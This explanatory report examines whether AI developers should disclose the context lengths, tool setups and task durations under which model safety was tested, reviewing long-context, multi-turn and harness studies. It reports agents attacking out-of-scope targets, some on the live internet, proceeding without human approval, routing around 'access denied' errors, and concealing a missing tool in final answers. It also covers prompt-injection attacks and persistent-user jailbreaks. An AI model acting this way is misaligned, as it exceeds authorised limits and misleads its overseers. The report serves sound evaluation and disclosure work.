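# Should AI developers disclose the conditions over which their models' safety was tested?

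## What is a tested safety range?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. The companies that develop these models publish how much text a model accepts, which tools it can operate, and how long it can work unsupervised. They also publish the results of safety tests, but the tests can cover a much narrower range of conditions than the companies advertise.

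The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a capacity of one million tokens. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, so the model can take in several long novels at once. According to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can also run engineering work "for days" and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further AI workers that each take on part of a job. A common kind of safety test is far shorter, with a tester sending one harmful request and grading the one reply. Anthropic ran tests of this kind, along with longer conversations, on Claude Mythos 5.1, a close predecessor. Good results on one-paragraph requests do not by themselves establish that a model is safe on the third day of an engineering job.

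The *tested range* of a model is the set of text lengths, tool setups and task durations over which someone has measured its safety. The *supported range* is whatever the product accepts or its maker advertises, whether or not anyone has measured safety there.

### The parts of the system

The million tokens are the size of the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory because it holds all the text the model can draw on while writing a response, including the response itself. Each turn of a conversation, meaning one input and the model's output, fills more of the window. Long jobs would overflow it, so the software can apply compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a session with a summary so the work can continue.

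The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) defines it as a language model that chooses when to call a tool, which tool to call, and what inputs to give it. A tool can be a command line, a connection to another company's software, or a second agent. The tool's output goes into the model's context and affects its next action.

The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software between a model and its tools. It gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls, returns the results, and sets its memory and permissions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and model together. The same model in a different harness is therefore a different agent, and a test of one is not automatically a test of the other.

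Developers report their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish alongside the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. The main professional readers of system cards are deployers, the businesses or people who build the model into a product or run it for a task.

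Four kinds of safety behaviour are relevant here. A model should refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a poisoning. It should ignore planted instructions, such as a hidden line on a web page telling an agent to forward the user's email. It should stay within authorised limits, so that an agent with permission to edit one folder leaves the others alone. And it should report honestly, which includes admitting that a job failed. A single question and answer can test refusal fairly well, but it can hardly test whether an agent oversteps its permissions, because it gives the agent no job to do and no permissions to exceed.

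### Where behaviour held, where it weakened, and where nobody looked

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests after a long stretch of earlier text. The model refuses as reliably after 10,000 tokens and after 200,000 as it does with no earlier text, but noticeably less often after 500,000. The developer doesn't test beyond 500,000 tokens, although the product accepts a million.

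Refusal held at the two lower lengths and weakened at 500,000 tokens. The model's behavior above 500,000 is unknown, and its behavior at 300,000 is uncertain because the weakening starts somewhere between two measurements. The tested range includes 500,000 tokens despite the bad result there, because a measurement counts toward the range whether the model passed or failed. The alternative name, "validated safety operating range", can wrongly suggest that the model passed throughout the range.

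Saying that a behaviour "held" also requires a standard. A developer might mean that the model did as well as it does in short exchanges, or that failures stayed below some fixed rate, and the same data can meet one standard but not the other. The tested range also differs between behaviours. For example, a developer may have found that refusal holds at 200,000 tokens but never checked honest reporting at that length.

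For a deployer, a bad result is often more useful than a blank. Someone who knows that refusal weakens at 500,000 tokens can end sessions earlier or add a second check. Someone facing a blank has to guess, and "unsafe" would be as much of a guess as "safe". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, supplies arithmetic that makes this exact. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at a worrying rate $p_u$ or at a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$. If $n$ independent trials turn up no harm at all, the odds in favour of the worrying rate shrink by the factor

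$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

If 520 prompts produce no failures, the factor for rates of 1% and 0.5% is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, so the same result changes the odds only slightly. In an untested region, $n$ is zero and the factor is exactly 1, so the odds don't change. The prior odds need not be even, and they may rest on good grounds, such as tests under similar conditions, or on none.

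Kaur cautions that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers tried to provoke harm, how they scored the replies, which threats they had in mind and how they drew their sample. "Refusal held at 200,000 tokens" therefore describes how the model responded to a particular set of requests, as judged by a particular grader.

### Carrying a result beyond the test

Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work properly its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a clear highway may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles.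 Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without a defined domain, because it has too many possible uses.

A tested range is similar to an operational design domain but differs from it in two ways. First, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines a design domain as the conditions under which a system is "intended to function safely", and these may include conditions that have not been tested. Second, a tested range describes conditions such as text length and running time, which are not among Khlaaf's categories for a design domain. Those categories include the field of application, the people involved and the characteristics that discrimination law protects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise builds its domain from conditions such as the use case, the customers, the jurisdiction and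 the cost of failure. These conditions matter at least as much as length does. An agent can be well inside its tested range for length, tools and duration while working in a language or a trade that no test covered, so a statement of tested range can only be part of the description.

Kaur lists three requirements for any inference from a test to real use, including from a short test to a long job. The sample must be large enough to detect the difference that matters, the test inputs must represent the inputs the system will receive, and success must reflect something general about the model, not just skill at those particular test items. Adding more short prompts increases the sample size but doesn't make the inputs more representative of long jobs.

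It is sometimes reasonable to infer how a model will behave in conditions that weren't tested. If a behaviour held at 50,000 tokens and at 500,000, it probably held at 200,000, though this isn't guaranteed. If two setups differ only in the colour of the user's screen, there is no plausible way for that difference to affect safety. A developer can also test under harsher conditions than customers will meet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the safeguards that the company adds in production. It is reasonable to infer that the shipped product, which has those safeguards, does at least as well.

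That inference is sensible, but it may be wrong. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards send many flagged queries on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. A customer whose query is rerouted gets an answer from a different model, so a test of Fable alone would not have covered that answer. The example also shows that a developer can test a configuration that no customer can buy, so the tested range need not lie inside the supported one.

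Some reasoning of this sort is unavoidable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use, and a rule that every use must match a test would forbid nearly all use. Problems arise when nobody notices that the reasoning needs to be justified. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), deployers who see an agent score well on a benchmark naturally assume that it is ready for real-world use.

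### Length, tools and duration

Length is the amount of text in the context window at a given moment. Tokens are easy to count, which makes length seem the simplest of the three dimensions, but the count doesn't distinguish between kinds of text. A 300,000-token contract archive, a conversation of several hundred turns and a pile of tool results can all have the same length. The maximum length also depends on the product as well as the model. For example, Anthropic gives the older Claude Opus 4.8 a million-token window on its own platform and a 200,000-token window on Microsoft Foundry.

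Tools have no natural scale. No range of setups lies between one with web search and one with a payment system, so the argument that worked for 200,000 tokens does not apply. The setups also vary widely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* separates agents with a fixed task and a few relevant tools from general-purpose ones that can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Where several agents work together, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes the channel between them, with its messages, delegated tasks and passwords, in what an assessor must test. Having no tools is also a setup. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) notes that safety benchmarks usually query a "bare" model while real deployments wrap it in other software, and treats the bare call as one configuration to compare with the rest. Deployers write many of those wrappers themselves,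 so a developer cannot test them all in advance and has to pick examples.

Duration is how long an agent works without a person. It is separate from length because compaction, which replaces earlier work with summaries, lets a job continue beyond what the context window can hold. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day. No million-token window could hold that code at once. In such a job the agent may work from summaries much of the time, and a summary can lose things, including the user's instruction about what not to touch. Length and duration are worth testing separately because a test with one enormous document never exercises compaction, and a test with many compactions may never fill the window.

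Clock time is the most familiar unit of duration, and developers like to advertise it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But the same models have a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, so the same steps might take as little as 12 hours. Clock time also overstates the work of an agent that waits all night for another program to finish, and understates the work of a hundred subagents running in parallel for an hour. Counts of turns, tool calls or total tokens avoid these distortions but introduce others, since one turn may contain a single sentence or several hours of work. Counting the tasks that an agent completes in sequence captures a further effect, which is what each finished task leaves behind for the next. No unit is right for every purpose, and "tested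 for eight hours" means little without at least one of the other measures.

How long a model runs can matter even if its behaviour never changes. Suppose each action an agent takes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overstepping its permissions, however long the agent has been running. A test of 500 separate actions would find no overstep about 95% of the time, but a job of 10,000 actions would include at least one about 63% of the time. OpenAI makes this point about persistent models, which have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The tendency to overstep could also get worse as the job goes on. OpenAI describes a third possibility, in which each step looks acceptable by itself but the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A test that grades actions one at a time cannot catch this, however many it grades.

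The three dimensions also affect one another. Tool results take up space in the window, longer jobs trigger more compaction, and each web page an agent opens may contain a planted instruction. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million tokens without tools, then tests it with twenty tools on tasks of 10,000 tokens. "Tested up to a million tokens and with twenty tools" would describe each test accurately but still be badly misleading, because nobody tried the two together. Testing every combination takes a lot of work. Five lengths, four tool setups and five durations make 100 combinations, and checking four safety behaviours in each would require 400 measurements, some from runs that last for days.

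### Who should be told, and must they be?

The question is whether a model's documentation should state the lengths, tool setups and durations at which the developer tested each safety behaviour, and mark the parts of the supported range that the developer did not test. Developers could do this without more testing, since "We did not test refusal above 200,000 tokens" would be a complete answer. The product could also still run outside the tested range. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* goes further and proposes that an agent should recognise when it has left its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or call for help.

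Researchers have already asked for similar disclosures. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluation reports to state their assumptions, limitations and scope, including whether the testers examined a model alone or in its scaffolding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for an account of which deployment settings a test represents poorly and how far that limits its conclusions. *Audit Cards* leaves open who should receive the information, which matters a lot for a tested range. A deployer can act on technical detail by capping session length or removing a tool. A member of the public using a chatbot controls almost none of this and could use only a much shorter statement. A developer could give a regulator or outside auditor, in confidence, details that it would not want to publish.

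It also matters whether disclosure is voluntary or required, because a developer who discloses voluntarily can stop when the results are embarrassing. A requirement could come from a contract, an industry standard or a statute. In each case, someone must have the power to check the developer's statement and to act if it is false. The requirement must also define the range precisely enough that two developers who ran the same tests would report the same range.

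## Does safety behaviour change as conversations and inputs grow longer?

Researchers have found changes in safety behaviour with both long inputs and long conversations, but the changes differ so much that a result from one is a poor guide to the other. When a user attaches a long archive and asks one question about it, the model has more text to search. Asking for the same forbidden thing fifty times also puts pressure on the model and builds up a record of its own earlier replies.

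### More text, same request

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, came close to varying only length. They took 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents in areas such as fraud and disinformation. Its tools are simulated, so the agents' actions have no real effects. Each task came with a hint and step-by-step instructions, because the researchers wanted tasks that every model could complete in a short context. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of other text and measured how often each model refused and how much of the task it completed.

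The padding consisted of random tokens, passages of fiction, articles related to the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It went either before the task, as if earlier work had filled the context window, or after it, as if the user had added material.

Adding random tokens after the task affected the four models differently. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this setup. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens and more often as it neared its 128,000-token limit. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused about 80% of the tasks without padding and fewer as the text grew, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Hadeliya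 and colleagues give a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens in their abstract, but in their results section they describe it as half the starting level, which would be about 40%.

The changes in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok are also less informative about safety than they look. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so it was becoming less capable in general. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that refused every request because it was malfunctioning would still have a perfect refusal rate. Grok completed none of the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, and its score on the harmful ones had dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000. It refused less often, but it could do little of what the harmful tasks required. Judged by refusal rates alone, GPT-4.1-nano would seem to have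 become safer and Grok more dangerous, when both were failing at ordinary tasks.

The kind and position of the padding also mattered. Descriptions of other tasks hurt GPT-4.1-nano's performance most and fiction hurt it least, and for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, text before the task did less damage than text after it. "Tested at 200,000 tokens" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also says what the tokens were and where they were placed relative to the task. With longer padding, Grok was also more likely to refuse only after it had used a tool. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but a plain refusal rate counts them as successes even if the agent had already run a harmful search.

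Hadeliya and colleagues could not afford to test any of Anthropic's Claude models, and the four models they did test have all since had successors. One of the four, GPT-4.1-nano, judged what counted as a refusal for three of them, including itself. The study is good evidence that refusal rates can rise or fall as text accumulates, but weak evidence about any model on sale today.

A larger study found much less change, at least for requests that were easy to recognise. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid 100 harmful requests in the text of books and asked 15 models a neutral question about the contents. When the text stated the harmful request outright, the models gave safe responses 100% of the time with no surrounding text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, 14 of the 15 models were above 90%, while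 Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

Average safety was much lower when the text only implied the harmful aim. It was 55% with no surrounding text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Most of the drop came from the model having to infer the aim, and nearly all of the further drop came in the first 16,000 tokens.

Confusion explains less here than it does for GPT-4.1-nano. Fu and colleagues gave three of the models harmless puzzles with the same structure. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b solved 100% of the hardest type, so it could evidently put the pieces together, but it responded safely to only 40% of the harmful equivalents. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. The measure of safety is lenient, though. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fully meeting the harmful aim, counted as unsafe, so a response that gave some harmful help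 could still count as safe. The 64,000-token inputs are also only about a sixteenth of the million-token windows that developers now advertise.

### More turns, under pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested how three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, respond to a user who persists with a harmful request. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4, an automated classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

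In the study's short conversations, the model and the simulated user each produced two alternatives at every step, and the researchers followed every branch, which gave 2,048 complete dialogues per run. Because the number of branches doubles at every step, following them all becomes impossible at greater lengths, so for the long conversations the researchers sampled 2,500 single threads for each model and request. They measured length as "depth", which counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

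| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety fell in all six combinations, from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the decline had happened by the sixth reply.

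Each of these numbers is the share of replies that were safe at a given point in the conversation, so they do not simply reflect the extra chances that a persistent user gets. Something about the conversation history made unsafe replies more likely.

The study does not show that length was the cause, because it has no comparison group in which a friendly user chats for fifty exchanges and then makes the harmful request once. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grew together, and they describe their result as an effect of sustained persistence. They found that the simulated user's messages became milder over time while the model's replies kept getting less safe, which suggests that the latest message was not the only thing that mattered. But they point out that a user can still pursue a harmful goal in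 mildly worded messages.

Conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figure for the fifty-first reply combines models that have just given their first unsafe reply with models that first did so forty replies earlier and never recovered. These are different problems for a deployer, because ending the session at the first unsafe reply would prevent later unsafe replies but not the first one.

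Another weakness is that a single classifier judged the replies. No person checked its labels, and the hostile conversation around a reply may have influenced its score. The models are small enough for researchers to run on their own machines, and because each one faced a copy of itself, a more capable model also faced a more capable opponent. The thousands of conversations make the results precise, but only for the two harmful requests tested. The study shows that a model can give a good first reply and a very poor fiftieth one, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens with a large commercial model.

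### More turns, without an attacker

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) found that models became safer after doing routine work, which suggests that more turns do not by themselves reduce safety. Seven open models completed up to 20 routine jobs, such as checking an account balance or reading email, before receiving one of 400 harmful requests. All seven were safer after 20 jobs than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 6% of the time when the harmful request came first, 39% after one routine job and 58% after twenty.

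Both studies tested Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Its safety rose from 83% to 92% over 20 routine jobs, but under Salmani and Lewis's persistent user it fell to 15% on one request and 36% on the other. The studies used different requests and judges, so the levels can't be compared, but the directions of change can.

When Sun and colleagues repeated their test on AgentHarm, the source of Hadeliya's tasks, safety rose by an average of 23 percentage points. The agents' scores on ordinary tool use barely changed in most cases, so confusion doesn't explain the improvement. The content of the context seems to matter more than its length. When the researchers replaced the routine requests with random text but kept the agent's replies, the gain for Llama-3.3-70B shrank from 38 points to 2. But Qwen3.5-9B gained slightly more with the random text than with the real requests, so the explanation is still incomplete.

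Unlike attackers, vulnerable users aren't trying to defeat a model's safeguards, but they may push against them for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and lawsuits allege that ChatGPT deepened some users' delusions. Much of the 2026 research on larger commercial models concerns conversations with vulnerable users.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Each model was given none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same 12 test messages. People rated the responses for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2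 became less risky, and challenged the delusion or directed the man towards help more strongly when they had seen more of the conversation.

The whole conversation was only about 30,000 tokens, a small fraction of what most of these models accept, so an overloaded context window is unlikely to have caused the changes. The history also grew more alarming as it grew longer. GPT-4o may have been following the story, and Claude may have been responding to clearer evidence that the man was ill. Nicholls and colleagues can't separate these effects from length without a test that adds neutral conversation while holding the man's condition constant. They also collected only one response to each message at each level of history.

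In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm. When they added 350 more messages of history before a conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, they adjusted for how often the chatbot had behaved badly earlier in the conversation. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional responses by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. They found no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm. This adjustment makes the study one of the better attempts to isolate the effect of length in realistic conversations, although it doesn't account for changes in what users wrote.

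The main model in that length analysis was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. It had done well in the shorter version of the test, where its rates of actively facilitating harm were below 1%. As length increased, one of its safety behaviours got worse and another showed no detectable change.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with increasingly distressed users who held delusional beliefs. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. The study didn't vary the number of turns, so it doesn't show how the two models would behave over 160 turns.

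### What a short test can predict

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, all 15 models scored 100% on explicit requests with no surrounding text. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 still scored 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 55%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the short results alone.

The models' safety rankings also changed with input length. On requests with an implied aim, GPT-oss-120b was the safest of the 15 models in the short condition, averaging 91% over three types of puzzle, but at 64,000 tokens it averaged 40% and ranked ninth. Qwen3-next-80b rose from 44% to 60%, and from ninth place to fourth. A deployer who chose between the two on the short test would have picked the less safe model for long documents.

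Short tests can also hide how much a setting affects safety. GPT-oss-120b lets users choose how much reasoning it does before it answers. With no surrounding text, its safety was 91% at medium effort and 92% at high effort. At 64,000 tokens, it was 40% at medium effort and 63% at high effort. A developer who tested only short inputs might reasonably have concluded that medium effort was enough.

Even a fairly long test can stop too early. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who slowly becomes psychotic. Four models never treated the messages as signs of illness. Six others began to do so only between day 21 and day 26, so by this measure all ten looked alike on day 20. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly. The script grew more disturbing over time, and each model had only one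 conversation, so the exact days are not very informative. But a linear extrapolation from the first 20 days would have missed the change in all six models.

The same problem appears in work on accuracy and answer quality, even when the user is not hostile. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that ranking five models by their performance on complete, single-message tasks gave a different order from ranking them by how much performance they lost when the information arrived over several turns. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers one at a time instead of all at once. Models became less accurate and less willing to keep declining to answer when the user suggested something wrong, with average drops of up to 30%. In *The Age of Curiosity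 Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with simulated children, some models gave good first answers but got steadily worse as the child asked follow-up questions.

Short tests are useful, though slightly longer ones can be far more informative. Six replies were enough to reveal most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured over fifty-one. Knowing what will fill the context also makes it easier to guess whether safety will rise or fall. A persistent hostile user lowered safety in all six of Salmani and Lewis's combinations, and routine work raised it in all seven of Sun's models. But these patterns come from small open models, and even there the size of the effect varied widely. The gain from the same 20 routine jobs ranged from 9 to 52 points. A developer who wants to state how often a model refuses after 500,000 tokens, or after fifty attempts by the same user,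 has to measure it under those conditions.

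## Does safety behaviour depend on the tools and software around the model?

Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic, Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology so that anyone can use it. Both products have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns input into output. The output a user gets also depends on the harness, which is the tools and software around the model.

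A system prompt contains standing instructions that the harness places before the user's first message. The model processes it with the rest of the context window, so changing it can change the answer to the same question. Tools determine which actions the model can take. Permissions determine whether the harness carries out an action, blocks it or asks a person first. A fallback, such as Fable's rerouting of flagged queries, switches to a different model's weights.

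### With and without a system prompt

In September 2026, Anthropic published safety results for Claude Fable 5.1 in two settings. In one, the model had no system prompt and received requests through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The other was claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, with a near-final version of its system prompt. Anthropic left its additional production safeguards off in both, so the system prompt probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results.

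Another Claude model played the user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts had written. A conversation passed only if Fable behaved appropriately throughout.

| Subject of the conversation | Appropriate on the bare API | Appropriate on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

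The first two gaps are larger than the margins of error, but the election results show no detectable difference. Three other Claude models also did much better on suicide and self-harm with the system prompt. Opus 5 rose from 69% to 90%, Sonnet 5 from 63% to 90%, and Fable 5 from 58% to 100%.

A deployer can't assume that a different system prompt would have the same effect. Reviewers had noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and before launch Anthropic added language to the claude.ai prompt to discourage this. The 94% therefore comes from a prompt tailored to this model's known weaknesses. A fitness company whose prompt covers only workouts and billing might get a result closer to the 60%. Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to add their own safeguards in both areas.

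A system prompt can also make behaviour worse, so the bare API result is not a worst case. Anthropic found that when the model judged the harm to be low, it was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts asking it to state things it knew to be false.

Single-message tests barely detected the gap between the API and claude.ai. On single-message requests about suicide and self-harm, Fable gave harmless responses 99.3% of the time on the API and 100% on claude.ai.

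The setting even changed which model looked safer. On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the bare API (96.3% to 94.7%) but lower on claude.ai (98.5% to 99.5%). The differences are small, but both exceed the margins of error.

### Telling an agent when to ask

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI tested the agents with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions listing when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Users get the policy by default. The agents worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks hard, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

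| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

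The policy removed more than half of the bad outcomes for Sol, the older model, and about an eighth for Astra. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so Astra's overall change could be due to chance. Nearly all of Astra's apparent improvement was in transactions, which the policy specifically covers.

A deployer who dropped the confirmation policy would therefore take on much more risk with Sol than with Astra, at least on tasks like these. Someone who saw only the results with the policy, 8.0% and 3.0%, could not know that.

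### Saying what is out of bounds

Astra was far more sensitive to its instructions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had a recent reason to study the wording of instructions. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute acknowledges that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online, and suggests that clearer instruction might have prevented the behaviour.

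The test of Astra provides some evidence for that suggestion. Astra faced simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

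OpenAI published these results in Astra's system card, with a caveat from the institute that Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 12% is weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

Written instructions thus barely changed Astra's behaviour in the office tests but nearly eliminated the bad behaviour in the hacking tests. This is probably because the office instructions added less to what the model had already learned. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, so it was already cautious at office work without the written policy. It also had little room to improve, since even a perfect policy could have lowered its rate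 by only 3.4 points. In the hacking test, the original instructions were unclear on an important point, which the edit clarified. Neither OpenAI nor the institute tested this explanation directly.

The comparison of Sol and Astra suggests that newer models may well need less help from their setup in general. But the same model can be affected little by its setup in one kind of work and strongly in another, so a developer would have to show that setup matters little for each kind of work separately.

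Instructions to ask first also depend on someone being there to answer. In the institute's simulation, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. If a deployer runs an agent overnight with automatic replies, a confirmation policy does not ensure that a person has approved the agent's actions.

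### Tools, permissions and harnesses

Anthropic tested whether its models refused malicious requests in two tool setups. In Claude Code, where the model writes and runs software, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. When the models operated a computer through its screen and command line, Opus 5 refused 93.8% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%. The two tests used different requests, so the tools may not have caused the reversal. Even so, neither test would have been a good basis for predicting which model would refuse more in the other setup.

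Resistance to planted instructions also varied with the tools, but the weakest setup differed between tests. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Against a different Gray Swan attacker, which adapts to its target, 9.26% of attempts succeeded in coding, compared with 0.07% in computer use. A deployer who read only the first result might have added protection to a computer-use product when a coding product needed it more.

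Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's browsing in the harness of its Cowork product, using planted instructions in 110 web environments with ten attempts at each. With no added protection, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on a mode that screens incoming text for planted instructions and blocks dangerous tool calls. Cowork always screens incoming text, so no customer uses the unprotected version.

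Taking a tool away can also cause problems. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer did not mention that search was unavailable 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such deception. A deployer who disables Sol's search tool to keep it away from dangerous web pages could get less honest reports.

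The way a system refuses an action may matter as well. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model reviews certain commands and can deny them and tell the agent not to try anything similar. Astra never tried to get around these denials. But in 19% of runs where the obstacle was a warning from the workplace software, such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for another way to finish the task. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Astra seems to have been more likely to comply with an explicit denial than with an error message.

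OpenAI's comparison of Astra in Codex and in the harness for its always-on agents is the closest thing to a direct test of harness choice. Rates of severe misbehaviour in office tasks were similarly low, at 0.84% overall in the always-on harness and slightly higher in Codex. However, OpenAI also changed the confirmation policy and gave it higher priority in the always-on harness, so the effects of the harness and the policy could have cancelled out. In another test, a message board contained improper instructions from unknown agents. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs in the original test and in none in the always-on harness, where the policy restricts contact with outside agents. It never followed the instructions in either.

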